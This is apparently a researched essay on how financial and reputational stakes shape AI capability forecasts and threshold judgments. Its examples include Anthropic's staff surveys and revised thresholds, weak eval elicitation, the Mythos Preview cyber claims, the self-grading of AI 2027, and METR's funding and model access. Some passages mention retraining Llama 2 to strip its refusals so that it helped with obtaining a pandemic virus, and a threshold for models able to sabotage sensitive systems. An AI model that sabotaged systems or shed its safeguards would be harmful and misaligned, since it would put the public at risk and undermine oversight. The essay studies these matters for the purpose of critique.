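Checking only the "yes" answers brings the expected count closer to the truth as long as fewer than a third of people truly mean "yes", but makes it less accurate beyond that point. The habit therefore works well while models are plainly below a threshold but becomes harmful as they approach it, when the answer matters most.

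It is unclear how much this affected the real survey, because Anthropic does not report going back to any of the 11 who first said "no". If all five yeses were mistakes, almost a third of the staff surveyed had misunderstood the question, and some of the noes might have been mistakes too. But the mistake Anthropic described, having an easier task in mind, mostly produces false yeses. If that was the mistake, checking only the yeses would have distorted the result very little.

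One-sided checking is also unlikely to have hidden several yeses. With a one-in-five chance of misreading, four people who all meant "yes" would all be recorded as noes only about once in 600 surveys. For four true yeses to become none, the conversations themselves would have had to change people's minds. A single hidden "yes" is quite possible, though, and talking to a few of the 11 would have been an easy way to look for one.

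Anthropic ran a similar survey for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026. One of 18 people thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the answers without any follow-up, though it suspected that follow-up conversations would have lowered the numbers, as they had for Opus 4.6. Publishing the raw answers was an improvement, but the suspicion was less well founded, because the Opus 4.6 conversations involved only people who had said "yes" and so could not have raised the number.

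### Moving the line

A developer can also recheck the standard that a model is about to meet. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates try to write a complete protocol for making a difficult virus, and graders count the critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had treated an average of fewer than 4.5 failures among people using the model as an important warning sign. With Opus 4.6, it consulted experts and changed this to fewer than 1.8 because it thought the lower figure better reflected the difficulty of turning a protocol into real laboratory work. The change did not affect the result for Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic later reported that users of Mythos Preview averaged 4.3, which would have triggered the old warning but not the new one.

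Anthropic published the new figure before it gave staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, so the model's result probably did not prompt the change. But the average had already fallen from 8.4 with Opus 4 to 5.6 with Opus 4.5, perhaps partly because the Opus 4.5 group had four days instead of two, and the company could see that it was approaching the old figure. The change had little practical effect because Anthropic applied its safeguards against known biological weapons to Mythos Preview anyway.

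Anthropic also changed its threshold for new weapons. In April it conceded that under "a very literal reading" of its wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave significant help to the relevant attackers, just by making them more productive. It had meant much larger help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and thought it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the updated threshold among the changes to the policy.

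Both changes may well have been improvements, and Anthropic explained them openly. Their timing is still a concern, because one-sided checking can affect standards as well as answers. A company that examines its warning signs mainly when a model is about to trigger them will find the real flaws in those that are too sensitive and leave alone those that are not sensitive enough.

But not every change made thresholds harder to cross. The rewritten policy has a threshold for models with extensive access to sensitive systems and enough independence to sabotage them. Anthropic describes it as similar in spirit to the old entry-level researcher threshold and believes several of its past models would meet it.

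### Weak tests and thin explanations

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of failing to elicit their models' full abilities and seldom explaining in their safety reports why their results meant that a model was safe.

The evidence of weak elicitation comes from tests that someone repeated or rescored. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic got 0.24 from the model's successor, so changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. On one set of hacking tests by Meta, other researchers raised the score from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts. Extra attempts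 alone can produce an increase that large, since a model that succeeds on 15% of tries has about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent tries.

One complaint is that companies rarely state what test result would change their minds. OpenAI judged its o3 model to be "on the cusp" of helping novices to create known biological threats. The model matched or clearly beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI thought scores on the fourth were nearing the maximum. OpenAI did not explain why these results put the model below the threshold for that capability. Google DeepMind reported results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), which compares several developers' reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, also recommends more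 transparency where reporting is limited.

No company appears to have replied in the comments on Stein-Perlman's post. Anthropic had already cautioned that its RE-Bench scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and one commenter defended high thresholds, arguing that models do better on short tests than on real work that demands a long memory. Stein-Perlman also called the elicitation examples cherry-picked, because outsiders could not see enough to be systematic. The examples show that large underestimates happen, but not how often. A low score can also lead to the right conclusion, as it did for Meta's model, which did not have dangerous hacking abilities even when properly tested.

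These failings can occur without a motive, because careless testing also makes models look weak and thorough elicitation takes staff time. A stake may matter mainly because it affects which problems a company tries to fix. If its new model does badly on a coding benchmark, the company will probably look for a fault in the test, since customers will see the score. It has less reason to investigate a low score on a weapons test. A difference in effort between the two kinds of test would therefore be better evidence of bias than low scores alone.

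Anthropic's later reports describe more thorough testing. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran each research test 30 times and in most cases reported the best result. On a programming task, an experimental scaffold raised the model's best speed-up from 190-fold to 427-fold. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that a bug had limited models to a fifth of the text they could handle at once. It reran the tests for Opus 4.6 and said the new scores did not affect its earlier determinations. It acknowledged that oversights it discovered late had put it at risk of underestimating its models.

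### The gain from seeming close

An ability that makes a model dangerous often also makes it valuable. A model that can break into software can also help a company find the weaknesses in its own, and one that can replace an AI researcher can probably do much other skilled work. A developer that warns of such abilities is therefore also claiming that its product will be valuable, which matters if it is selling shares, as Anthropic is. The warning may also attract researchers who want to work on the most powerful systems or on making them safe.

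Developers can gain influence over the law in a similar way. Legislators are more likely to act if they believe that danger is near, and to consult the companies closest to it. Karnofsky observes that regulators find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what none of them does yet. A company that adopts safeguards early can therefore help set the rules for its rivals. Karnofsky wanted safety frameworks to serve this purpose from the start, hoping they would reduce risk. A company with purely commercial aims could want the same thing. But regulation costs developers money, so a forecast that danger is near does not always suit them.

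A developer can gain from seeming close to a threshold and still lose money by crossing it. Suppose a threshold is 100 steps away, investors value a company at $10 million more for each step its best model seems to have taken, and crossing would cost the company $300 million in delays. The company would be $990 million better off at step 99, but only $700 million better off at step 100, because the delays would reduce its $1,000 million gain. It therefore does best if people believe its model is one step short of the threshold.

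These incentives would explain why a developer might say that its current model has not crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities but the next one could. An honest developer whose model was one step short would say the same. Outsiders can't tell from the wording alone whether a developer is honest, so they have to compare the claims with what the models can do.

### Was Claude Mythos Preview marketing?

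Mythos Preview is a good test case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 and described a leap in its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The company gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, rather than selling it generally. This programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic noted in the system card that its safety policy, which had no threshold for hacking, had not required the restriction.

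Sceptics saw Anthropic's report on Mythos as a boast. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who said that it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. If the claims of danger were mainly marketing, independent tests should have found a fairly ordinary model.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a clear improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The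 simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

Two months after the announcement, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Its index combines about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a weakness. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at tests of an early version of Mythos Preview or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Epoch AI took some of its scores from the developers, and one of the benchmarks with a large jump was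 Anthropic's own, but AISI's tests and other outside benchmarks also showed large jumps.

The claim about finding weaknesses is less certain. The number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing also paid for a lot of extra searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. A security start-up reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. In curl, heavily audited software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI rejected the view that the model's abilities were just "hype". It concluded that the model was very good at finding weaknesses but that its predecessors had been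 too, so the size of the practical advance was unclear.

Anthropic was therefore right about one half of its claim and may have overstated the other. Neither result explains why it restricted the model. Keeping a product from most customers loses revenue, which a company staging an empty publicity stunt would try to avoid. But Anthropic released a model of the same class, with slightly stronger hacking abilities, for general use in June. That two-month delay is short enough to fit either a security programme or a product launch. The restriction could have been both prudent and good advertising. Those who dismissed the warning because it helped Anthropic were still wrong about the model's ability to exploit weaknesses.

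### Stronger safeguards without proof

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated stronger safeguards against people using the model to make chemical and biological weapons. According to Karnofsky, the company acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had not shown that the model was dangerous, and more than nine months later, after significant effort that included a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

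This is hard to explain if developers always give in to the incentive to say "not yet". The safeguards took a lot of staff time and inconvenienced customers. Anthropic had to build filters into its production systems, keep updating them, deal with complaints about false alarms, decide who should be exempt and get other companies that served its models to run the same filters. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. A company looking for reasons to delay could have pointed to the missing evidence.

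The activation could still have served a different interest, since it showed the public that Anthropic had built something powerful. It also tells us little about how the company would behave at a threshold with more demanding requirements. Karnofsky describes robust protection against jailbreaks for these uses as ambitious but achievable, whereas the safeguards for the higher thresholds were "not close to achievable". Anthropic could be cautious in May 2025 because it could meet the requirements and keep selling the model. Developers should feel the most pressure to say that a model has not yet crossed a threshold when crossing it would mean they had to stop.

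The same launch included a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic applied the stronger safeguards to the other model as a precaution, but judged Sonnet 4 to be below the threshold and released it without them. Stein-Perlman objected that the company shared various test results but did not explain how it had reached that judgement.

### The determinations of late 2026

By mid-2026, tests could no longer show that the strongest models lacked dangerous research abilities. In June, METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR (2026) still thought, from the available evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

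Anthropic was already relying on judgement in April, when it determined that Mythos Preview was below the research threshold. Its main reason was that staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made that assessment by talking to employees and observing their work. Anthropic considered the decision informed but admitted that its basis was hard to show outsiders. The model had improved faster than the previous trend, which the company attributed to causes other than AI doing the research. It held this conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

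Anthropic's next determinations were similar. In July it found that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting for our Research Scientists and Engineers". In September it judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below the ability of the company's human researchers. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 using scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff, and had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Most of its evidence therefore came from Anthropic.

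METR recorded its observations of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. METR saw a substantial improvement over Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and based this mainly on a contest in AI training and on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the research threshold, and the next day declared the threshold met because of the models it expected to build. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticised the finding about the current model under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research.

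Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite removed most of its commitment to pause unilaterally. In April the company accepted that Mythos Preview met the new sabotage threshold, and in November it declared the research threshold met without waiting for a model that had visibly crossed it. This is what we would expect if the consequences of crossing a threshold had previously made Anthropic reluctant to declare one met. But its models also improved a great deal in those months, so even an unbiased company would have declared more thresholds met. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to judge the same models under both the old consequences and the new ones.

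## Advocates for and against regulation

People who want stronger AI regulation gain when the public believes dangerous capabilities are near. If those capabilities are two years away, legislators have to start now to have rules in time. Opponents of regulation gain when the public believes the date is distant, because rules written twenty years early will probably fit the technology badly and delay useful products without any benefit.

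In practice, campaigners benefit most from a less extreme date, one soon enough to be urgent but late enough for a law to help. A law takes a year or more to pass, so legislators could do little about a danger said to be three months away. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has given a timeline like this. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he said that humanity had "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines.

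Opponents of regulation who invest in AI companies want customers to expect powerful AI soon and legislators to think the danger is remote. A forecast of fast but undramatic progress serves both purposes. David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, described roughly that kind of progress in August 2025. In a statement reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he praised "strong improvement" in AI models but said that "Doomer narratives" of a rapid take-off to superintelligence had been wrong. Both Sacks and Aguirre may have been sincere.

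### Who pays the campaigners

Much of the money for advocating stronger AI rules comes from philanthropists. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is among the largest funders of work on AI risk. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who also invested in Anthropic's first funding round. In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million. Developers also fund this advocacy; in February 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards.

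Organisations funded by donors who fear AI would probably shrink if those donors came to think the danger was decades away. Sacks has gone much further, claiming that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it was turning the public against AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Even if the sum is right, it can't show who persuaded whom, because donors who already feared AI would have funded the same groups.

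On the other side, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in AI companies, which lose value if rules delay their products. Horowitz, Andreessen and colleagues (2026) believe that America's advantage depends on "enabling builders rather than slowing them down", according to the firm's website summary of *Replay 2025*, their conversation with Sacks. In August 2025 the firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light national rules over strict state ones. The two camps still disagreed a year later, when Sacks compared what Amodei wants to the office that issues American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

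Opponents of regulation have a more directly financial stake, but that does not necessarily bias them more. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers paid a flat fee were also biased towards their clients.

### What a false alarm costs

Advocates who exaggerate also risk having their failed forecasts used against their later warnings. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since become one of the best-known people to warn that AI could be catastrophic. In *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, Bolt (2026) argued against "AI doomerism" by citing Hinton's admission that the forecast had failed, although a mistake about hospital jobs is weak evidence about weapons or automated research.

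Whether this risk keeps advocates honest depends on how soon and how clearly a forecast can fail. Suppose that naming an alarmingly near date wins a campaigner 10 units of influence, makes a public failure 50 percentage points more likely, and that a failure costs 40 units. The expected cost is 0.5 × 40 = 20, twice the gain, so exaggerating does not pay. But a failure only hurts if people remember the forecast. If there is a 10% chance each year that they lose track of it, the expected cost for a date T years away is

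20 × 0.9ᵀ

The penalty for a failed forecast is 18 if the predicted date is next year and 7 if it is ten years away. Exaggeration starts to benefit the forecaster when the date is between six and seven years away. Vague wording reduces the penalty even more. If only a quarter of the audience would agree that the forecast had failed, the penalty for next year's date falls from 18 to 4.5.

Aguirre's remark has a near date but is hard to score. If machines have replaced nobody by 2028, he could still say that humanity made the decision in 2026 without noticing. Opponents who call rules "premature" often give no date. If they do predict that danger is decades away, only its early arrival can prove them wrong before then, whereas a forecast of danger by 2027 is wrong if none has appeared when 2028 begins.

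A mistaken forecast can also damage the reputations of other advocates. Bolt used Hinton's mistake against everyone who warns about AI, including people who never said anything about radiologists. An advocate who considers only their own reputation will therefore exaggerate more than is good for their side.

### What AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent dated forecast from people worried about AI. Published on 3 April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might automate programming and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the scenario was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for predictive accuracy.

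Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later backed down. He now works at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. The nonprofit runs entirely on donations and grants, according to EA Crux Project's *AI Futures Project*. Its staff therefore have some stake in public concern about AI, but Kokotajlo's record makes it hard to believe that he says these things for money.

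Many readers took the title of AI 2027 to mean that its authors expected superintelligence that year, but 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year, which can be well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is in the middle of 2029, and there is a 70% chance that the milestone comes after 2027.

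Forecasts of new technology are often lopsided, because a milestone can arrive only a few years early but may arrive many decades late. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Eli Lifland said the scenario's timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Co-author Scott Alexander admitted in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode "and because it would be annoying to change". Other authors had later medians, and Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, meaning he thought events would probably move more slowly.

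The AI 2027 team was open about the fact that the year in the title was a mode, but readers remember a title more easily than a caveat, and the scenario's front page had no note about the mode until November 2025. When newspapers reported in the following weeks that Kokotajlo had pushed back the date of humanity's possible destruction, several compared the old mode with a new median, which made the change look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them but concedes that the group had not reported its old medians very prominently. The episode also shows that forecasters can, perversely, lose credibility by revising a forecast honestly, since the revision drew bad headlines well before the original date could have been proved wrong.

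### The authors' marks for themselves

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published on 12 February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's predictions with events. For each measurable prediction, they estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. They concluded that progress on these quantities was about 65% as fast as predicted overall, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

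Results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. Progress on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete was either just ahead of schedule or a third behind, depending on whether the comparison used the scenario's published curve, which contained an error, or the correct one.

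The scenario's take-off runs from about 21 to about 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would run from about 32 months (21/0.65) to about 51 months (33/0.65), or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Two things suggest that Lifland and Kokotajlo carried out the exercise in good faith. They published a spreadsheet of every quantitative prediction and how they had resolved it. They also argued that the lower of their averages were the better guide. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Campaigners who wanted the public to think that the scenario was on schedule would have preferred the 84% figure.

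With the same figures, a grader can move the start of the take-off by almost a year just by choosing a different average. At 58% it would start in about April 2028, and at 84% in about May 2027. Grading the qualitative predictions leaves even more room for judgment. In the scenario, programming agents took instructions through the office messaging services Slack and Teams, and the authors counted this as correct in spirit, though they doubted that agents had been used this way much.

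A note added in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it at roughly 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and average. The update removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where the SWE-bench prediction had been far off. Its biggest error was on a measure of how much the public cares about AI, and it questioned whether a different measure would have been better. Both decisions are defensible, since old predictions are of little use for judging the current pace and people do seem to care more about AI than they did. But both would also raise the estimate, so one-sided checking may have affected this update too.

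One contested grade, however, counted against the scenario, which scored very badly on how much AI speeds up AI research. This was mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of 2025. One of them wrote, in a reply to an outside reviewer on Second Thoughts, that they had changed their minds about the level more than the rate. In another exchange with readers, the AI Futures Project called the grade arguably too harsh, but the authors had published it anyway.

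Todd (2026), an outside assessment titled *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, rates the scenario more favorably than the first self-grade did, ranking it among the most accurate forecasts of the period. The scenario projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. For the overall pace, Todd cites the scenario authors' own figure of 70–90%, so the support is only partly independent. Someone unconnected to the project could provide stronger evidence by regrading the original spreadsheet with nothing removed.

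### Dates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has also published a history of its authors' median forecasts for when AGI (artificial general intelligence) will arrive. It defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
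| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo expected AGI by about 2030 well before he joined OpenAI or founded an organization, which fits selection better than motivated reasoning. Lifland's history is more mixed. In 2021 he discounted early dates because he thought the people drawn to AI safety leaned towards them. By mid-2024 his own median had fallen to 2035, which he attributes at least partly to "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Those people may have had good arguments, but motivated reasoning would also produce this kind of shift after someone joins the field.

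Between April 2025 and January 2026 both men publicly moved their medians later, by about two and a half and three and a half years respectively. The scenario was then at its most famous, and an early date was most useful to anyone campaigning on it. Advocates who were simply picking convenient dates would not have made these changes.

Forecast dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, five days after METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027. This means an AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. They calculated that METR's estimates implied AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic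 by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the scenario. The speed-up also came sooner than they had forecast less than three months earlier, when even their most aggressive model gave one that large by November a chance of under 4%.

The November post mixes forecasting with advocacy, which the original scenario had tried to avoid. It calls pausing or slowing frontier development "incredibly urgent", and also says that the work was published quickly and may contain modelling errors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought that many of those now changing their dates should have done so months earlier.

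In August the authors had conceded that they might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when choosing numbers for their model. They had tried not to look at the model's results while choosing, though Lifland had seen results from a simplified version. Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date for automated programming. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three used one person's guesses and may share an error.

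Since August, the authors have also made their forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, which makes their dates harder to score. The condition is reasonable because they are asking for a slowdown and would otherwise look wrong if they succeeded. But if 2027 passes without a superhuman researcher, they can point to any pause or regulation as the reason, and Anthropic had already paused general releases by the end of November 2026. For the forecast to be scored fairly, they would need to say in advance how much delay a given slowdown should cause.

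### Sceptics under the same rules

Sacks is an obvious opponent of regulation to compare with *AI 2027*, but his August 2025 statement gives no date. He argued that leading models were similar in capability and kept overtaking one another, which should not happen in a rapid take-off. He was right about the market, but *AI 2027* did not place its take-off until 2027, so the observation could not refute that scenario. He also said that "this could change", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes, so his statement makes no prediction that can be checked.

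*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic's forum post, disputes the scenario directly and is just as concrete. Its predictions are for the end of 2027, so these marks are provisional, as the scenario's were in February.

| Prediction | Evidence in late 2026 | Mark so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not outperform most AI researchers or coders | In preliminary tests, Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at judging which research to pursue (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*) | Open, but in trouble |
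| AI does not substantially speed up software projects | AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7 (Lifland and colleagues) | Failing at one leading developer |
| AI makes the writer less than 25% more productive | A METR study found gains of 4–20% among programmers, which METR thought was too low | Nobody else can check it |
| AI takes few jobs outside some specific fields | There is no large effect on employment yet (Todd) | On track |

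The sceptic has underestimated technical progress but predicted its effects well. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on several technical measures, and underestimated revenue. The sceptic and *AI 2027* also disagree about whether AI will let a studio make a 2025-quality video game in a month by July 2027, which will be an unusually clear test of their forecasts.

Some sceptical forecasts have already failed. According to Todd, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" in 2025, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. A wish to avoid regulation does not explain Marcus's error, since he has long called for AI regulation, including before the US Senate in 2023.

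The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a sceptic, also grades his own forecasts. On 1 January 2018 he published tables of dated predictions about technology, which he reviewed every year. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, includes sections on what he nearly got wrong and what he missed. Later in 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he retired the tables because few dates remained and the technologies had gone in directions nobody had expected. A critic could suspect him of dropping awkward predictions and have the same suspicion about *AI 2027*, but without more evidence both suspicions would be equally weak.

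Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, comes closest to being Kokotajlo's opposite. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil argued that it was too early to pause. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is too far off for the fear of being wrong to keep a forecaster careful. But he also predicted that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is wrong about these, people will still remember the predictions, and he could be embarrassed.

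### Open models and biological weapons

Anyone can download the weights of an open model and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. If such models could help people make biological weapons, the case for restricting them would be strong, and companies that release or build on them would lose business. Advocates and opponents of regulation therefore both had a stake in a dispute that began in October 2023.

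That month Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues published a paper on whether releasing the weights of future models would "grant widespread access to pandemic agents". They had asked hackathon participants to use two versions of Meta's Llama 2 to find out how to obtain and release the 1918 influenza virus. The ordinary version usually refused to help, but the other, which the researchers had retrained to stop refusing, gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models would enable more people to acquire such viruses.

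In November a pseudonymous critic, 1a3orn, replied in an essay called *Propaganda or Science* that the hackathon had not measured uplift because it had no group working with only a search engine. 1a3orn also examined the evidence behind calls to restrict open models and found that much of it was weak and came from groups funded by Open Philanthropy.

The researchers had a partial defence, since their conclusion was about future models. They had also shown that removing the safeguards made a model far more willing to help, which matters if later models know more. But the critic was right that without a control group they had little basis for saying how dangerous that help would be.

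In January 2024, the think tank RAND published a study with the missing comparison. Teams planned biological attacks using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model, and experts rated the plans. RAND found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. It had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023, but still published a result inconvenient to that funder. The study had so few teams that it could have missed a moderate effect, and it tested only the models of 2023. The following month, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and elsewhere concluded in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that research so far was not enough to determine how much risk open models added beyond the risk from existing technology.

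The forecast has held up better than the experiment behind it. By September 2026 Anthropic had judged that its strongest models, which are closed, exceeded its threshold for known biological weapons. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites an estimate that the best Chinese models, many of which are open, were only about four months behind the American leaders, but suggests that the true gap is larger. If the gap is close to four months, open models with similar abilities will follow soon unless their developers find safeguards that survive retraining.

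## Testers and forecasters who depend on funding and access

Outside testers neither sell models nor campaign for laws, but they need funding and access to models, and both needs can bias their judgment of when a capability will arrive. Donors and governments fund work on dangers that seem near, so an alarming result may help a tester win the next grant. Developers choose who may examine an unreleased model, so a tester who hopes to be invited again has a reason to reach conclusions the developer will accept.

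Testers can be under pressure even when nobody threatens them. Developers take part in outside tests voluntarily and have a lot of say over the terms, so testers may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead to their losing access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Researchers who probe models also risk legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). If a tester hopes to examine ten more of a developer's models, and thinks a harsh report would make exclusion 20 percentage points more likely, publishing it reduces the expected number of future evaluations by two (10 × 0.2). If the same report made a $5 million grant 20 percentage points more likely, it would also bring in an expected $1 million.

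The pressures from donors and developers need not cancel out, because donors mostly care about the danger from AI in general, while each developer cares about its own models. A tester who gave in to both would publish frightening forecasts for the industry and mild assessments of the models it had just tested. An honest tester would do the same if AI were improving fast but not yet dangerous, so this pattern alone doesn't show bias.

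### How METR pays for its work

METR is funded mainly by donations and has never accepted money from AI companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AISI. It earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office. However, developers give it a lot of free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

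METR was once open to donations from AI developers' employees, provided that the donors were not senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any donation made by an employee of a frontier AI company or at such an employee's direction. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to reducing other conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the reports they affect.

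These rules cover funding from developers more fully than the influence of what donors hope for. In late 2025 METR (2025) asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, including assessing whether the AI industry posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems. By August 2026 METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. Donors may have given more because the danger seemed nearer or because METR's work impressed them, and the total raised isn't enough to tell which.

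Staff can also have a personal stake because of their career hopes, which a rule about donations does not address. METR recruits people who might otherwise work for developers, where pay is rising fast, and some of its staff may want such a job later. Karnofsky, for instance, helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks before he joined Anthropic.

### What developers could block

When METR ran its early pilot tests of GPT-4 and Claude, it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. For this reason, METR asked people in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* not to call the tests audits. Its testers also could not retrain GPT-4 to draw out hidden abilities and never saw the final version. METR's terms have since improved, though unevenly.

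| METR's work | Developer's power over publication | What changed, by METR's account |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Total | Not disclosed |
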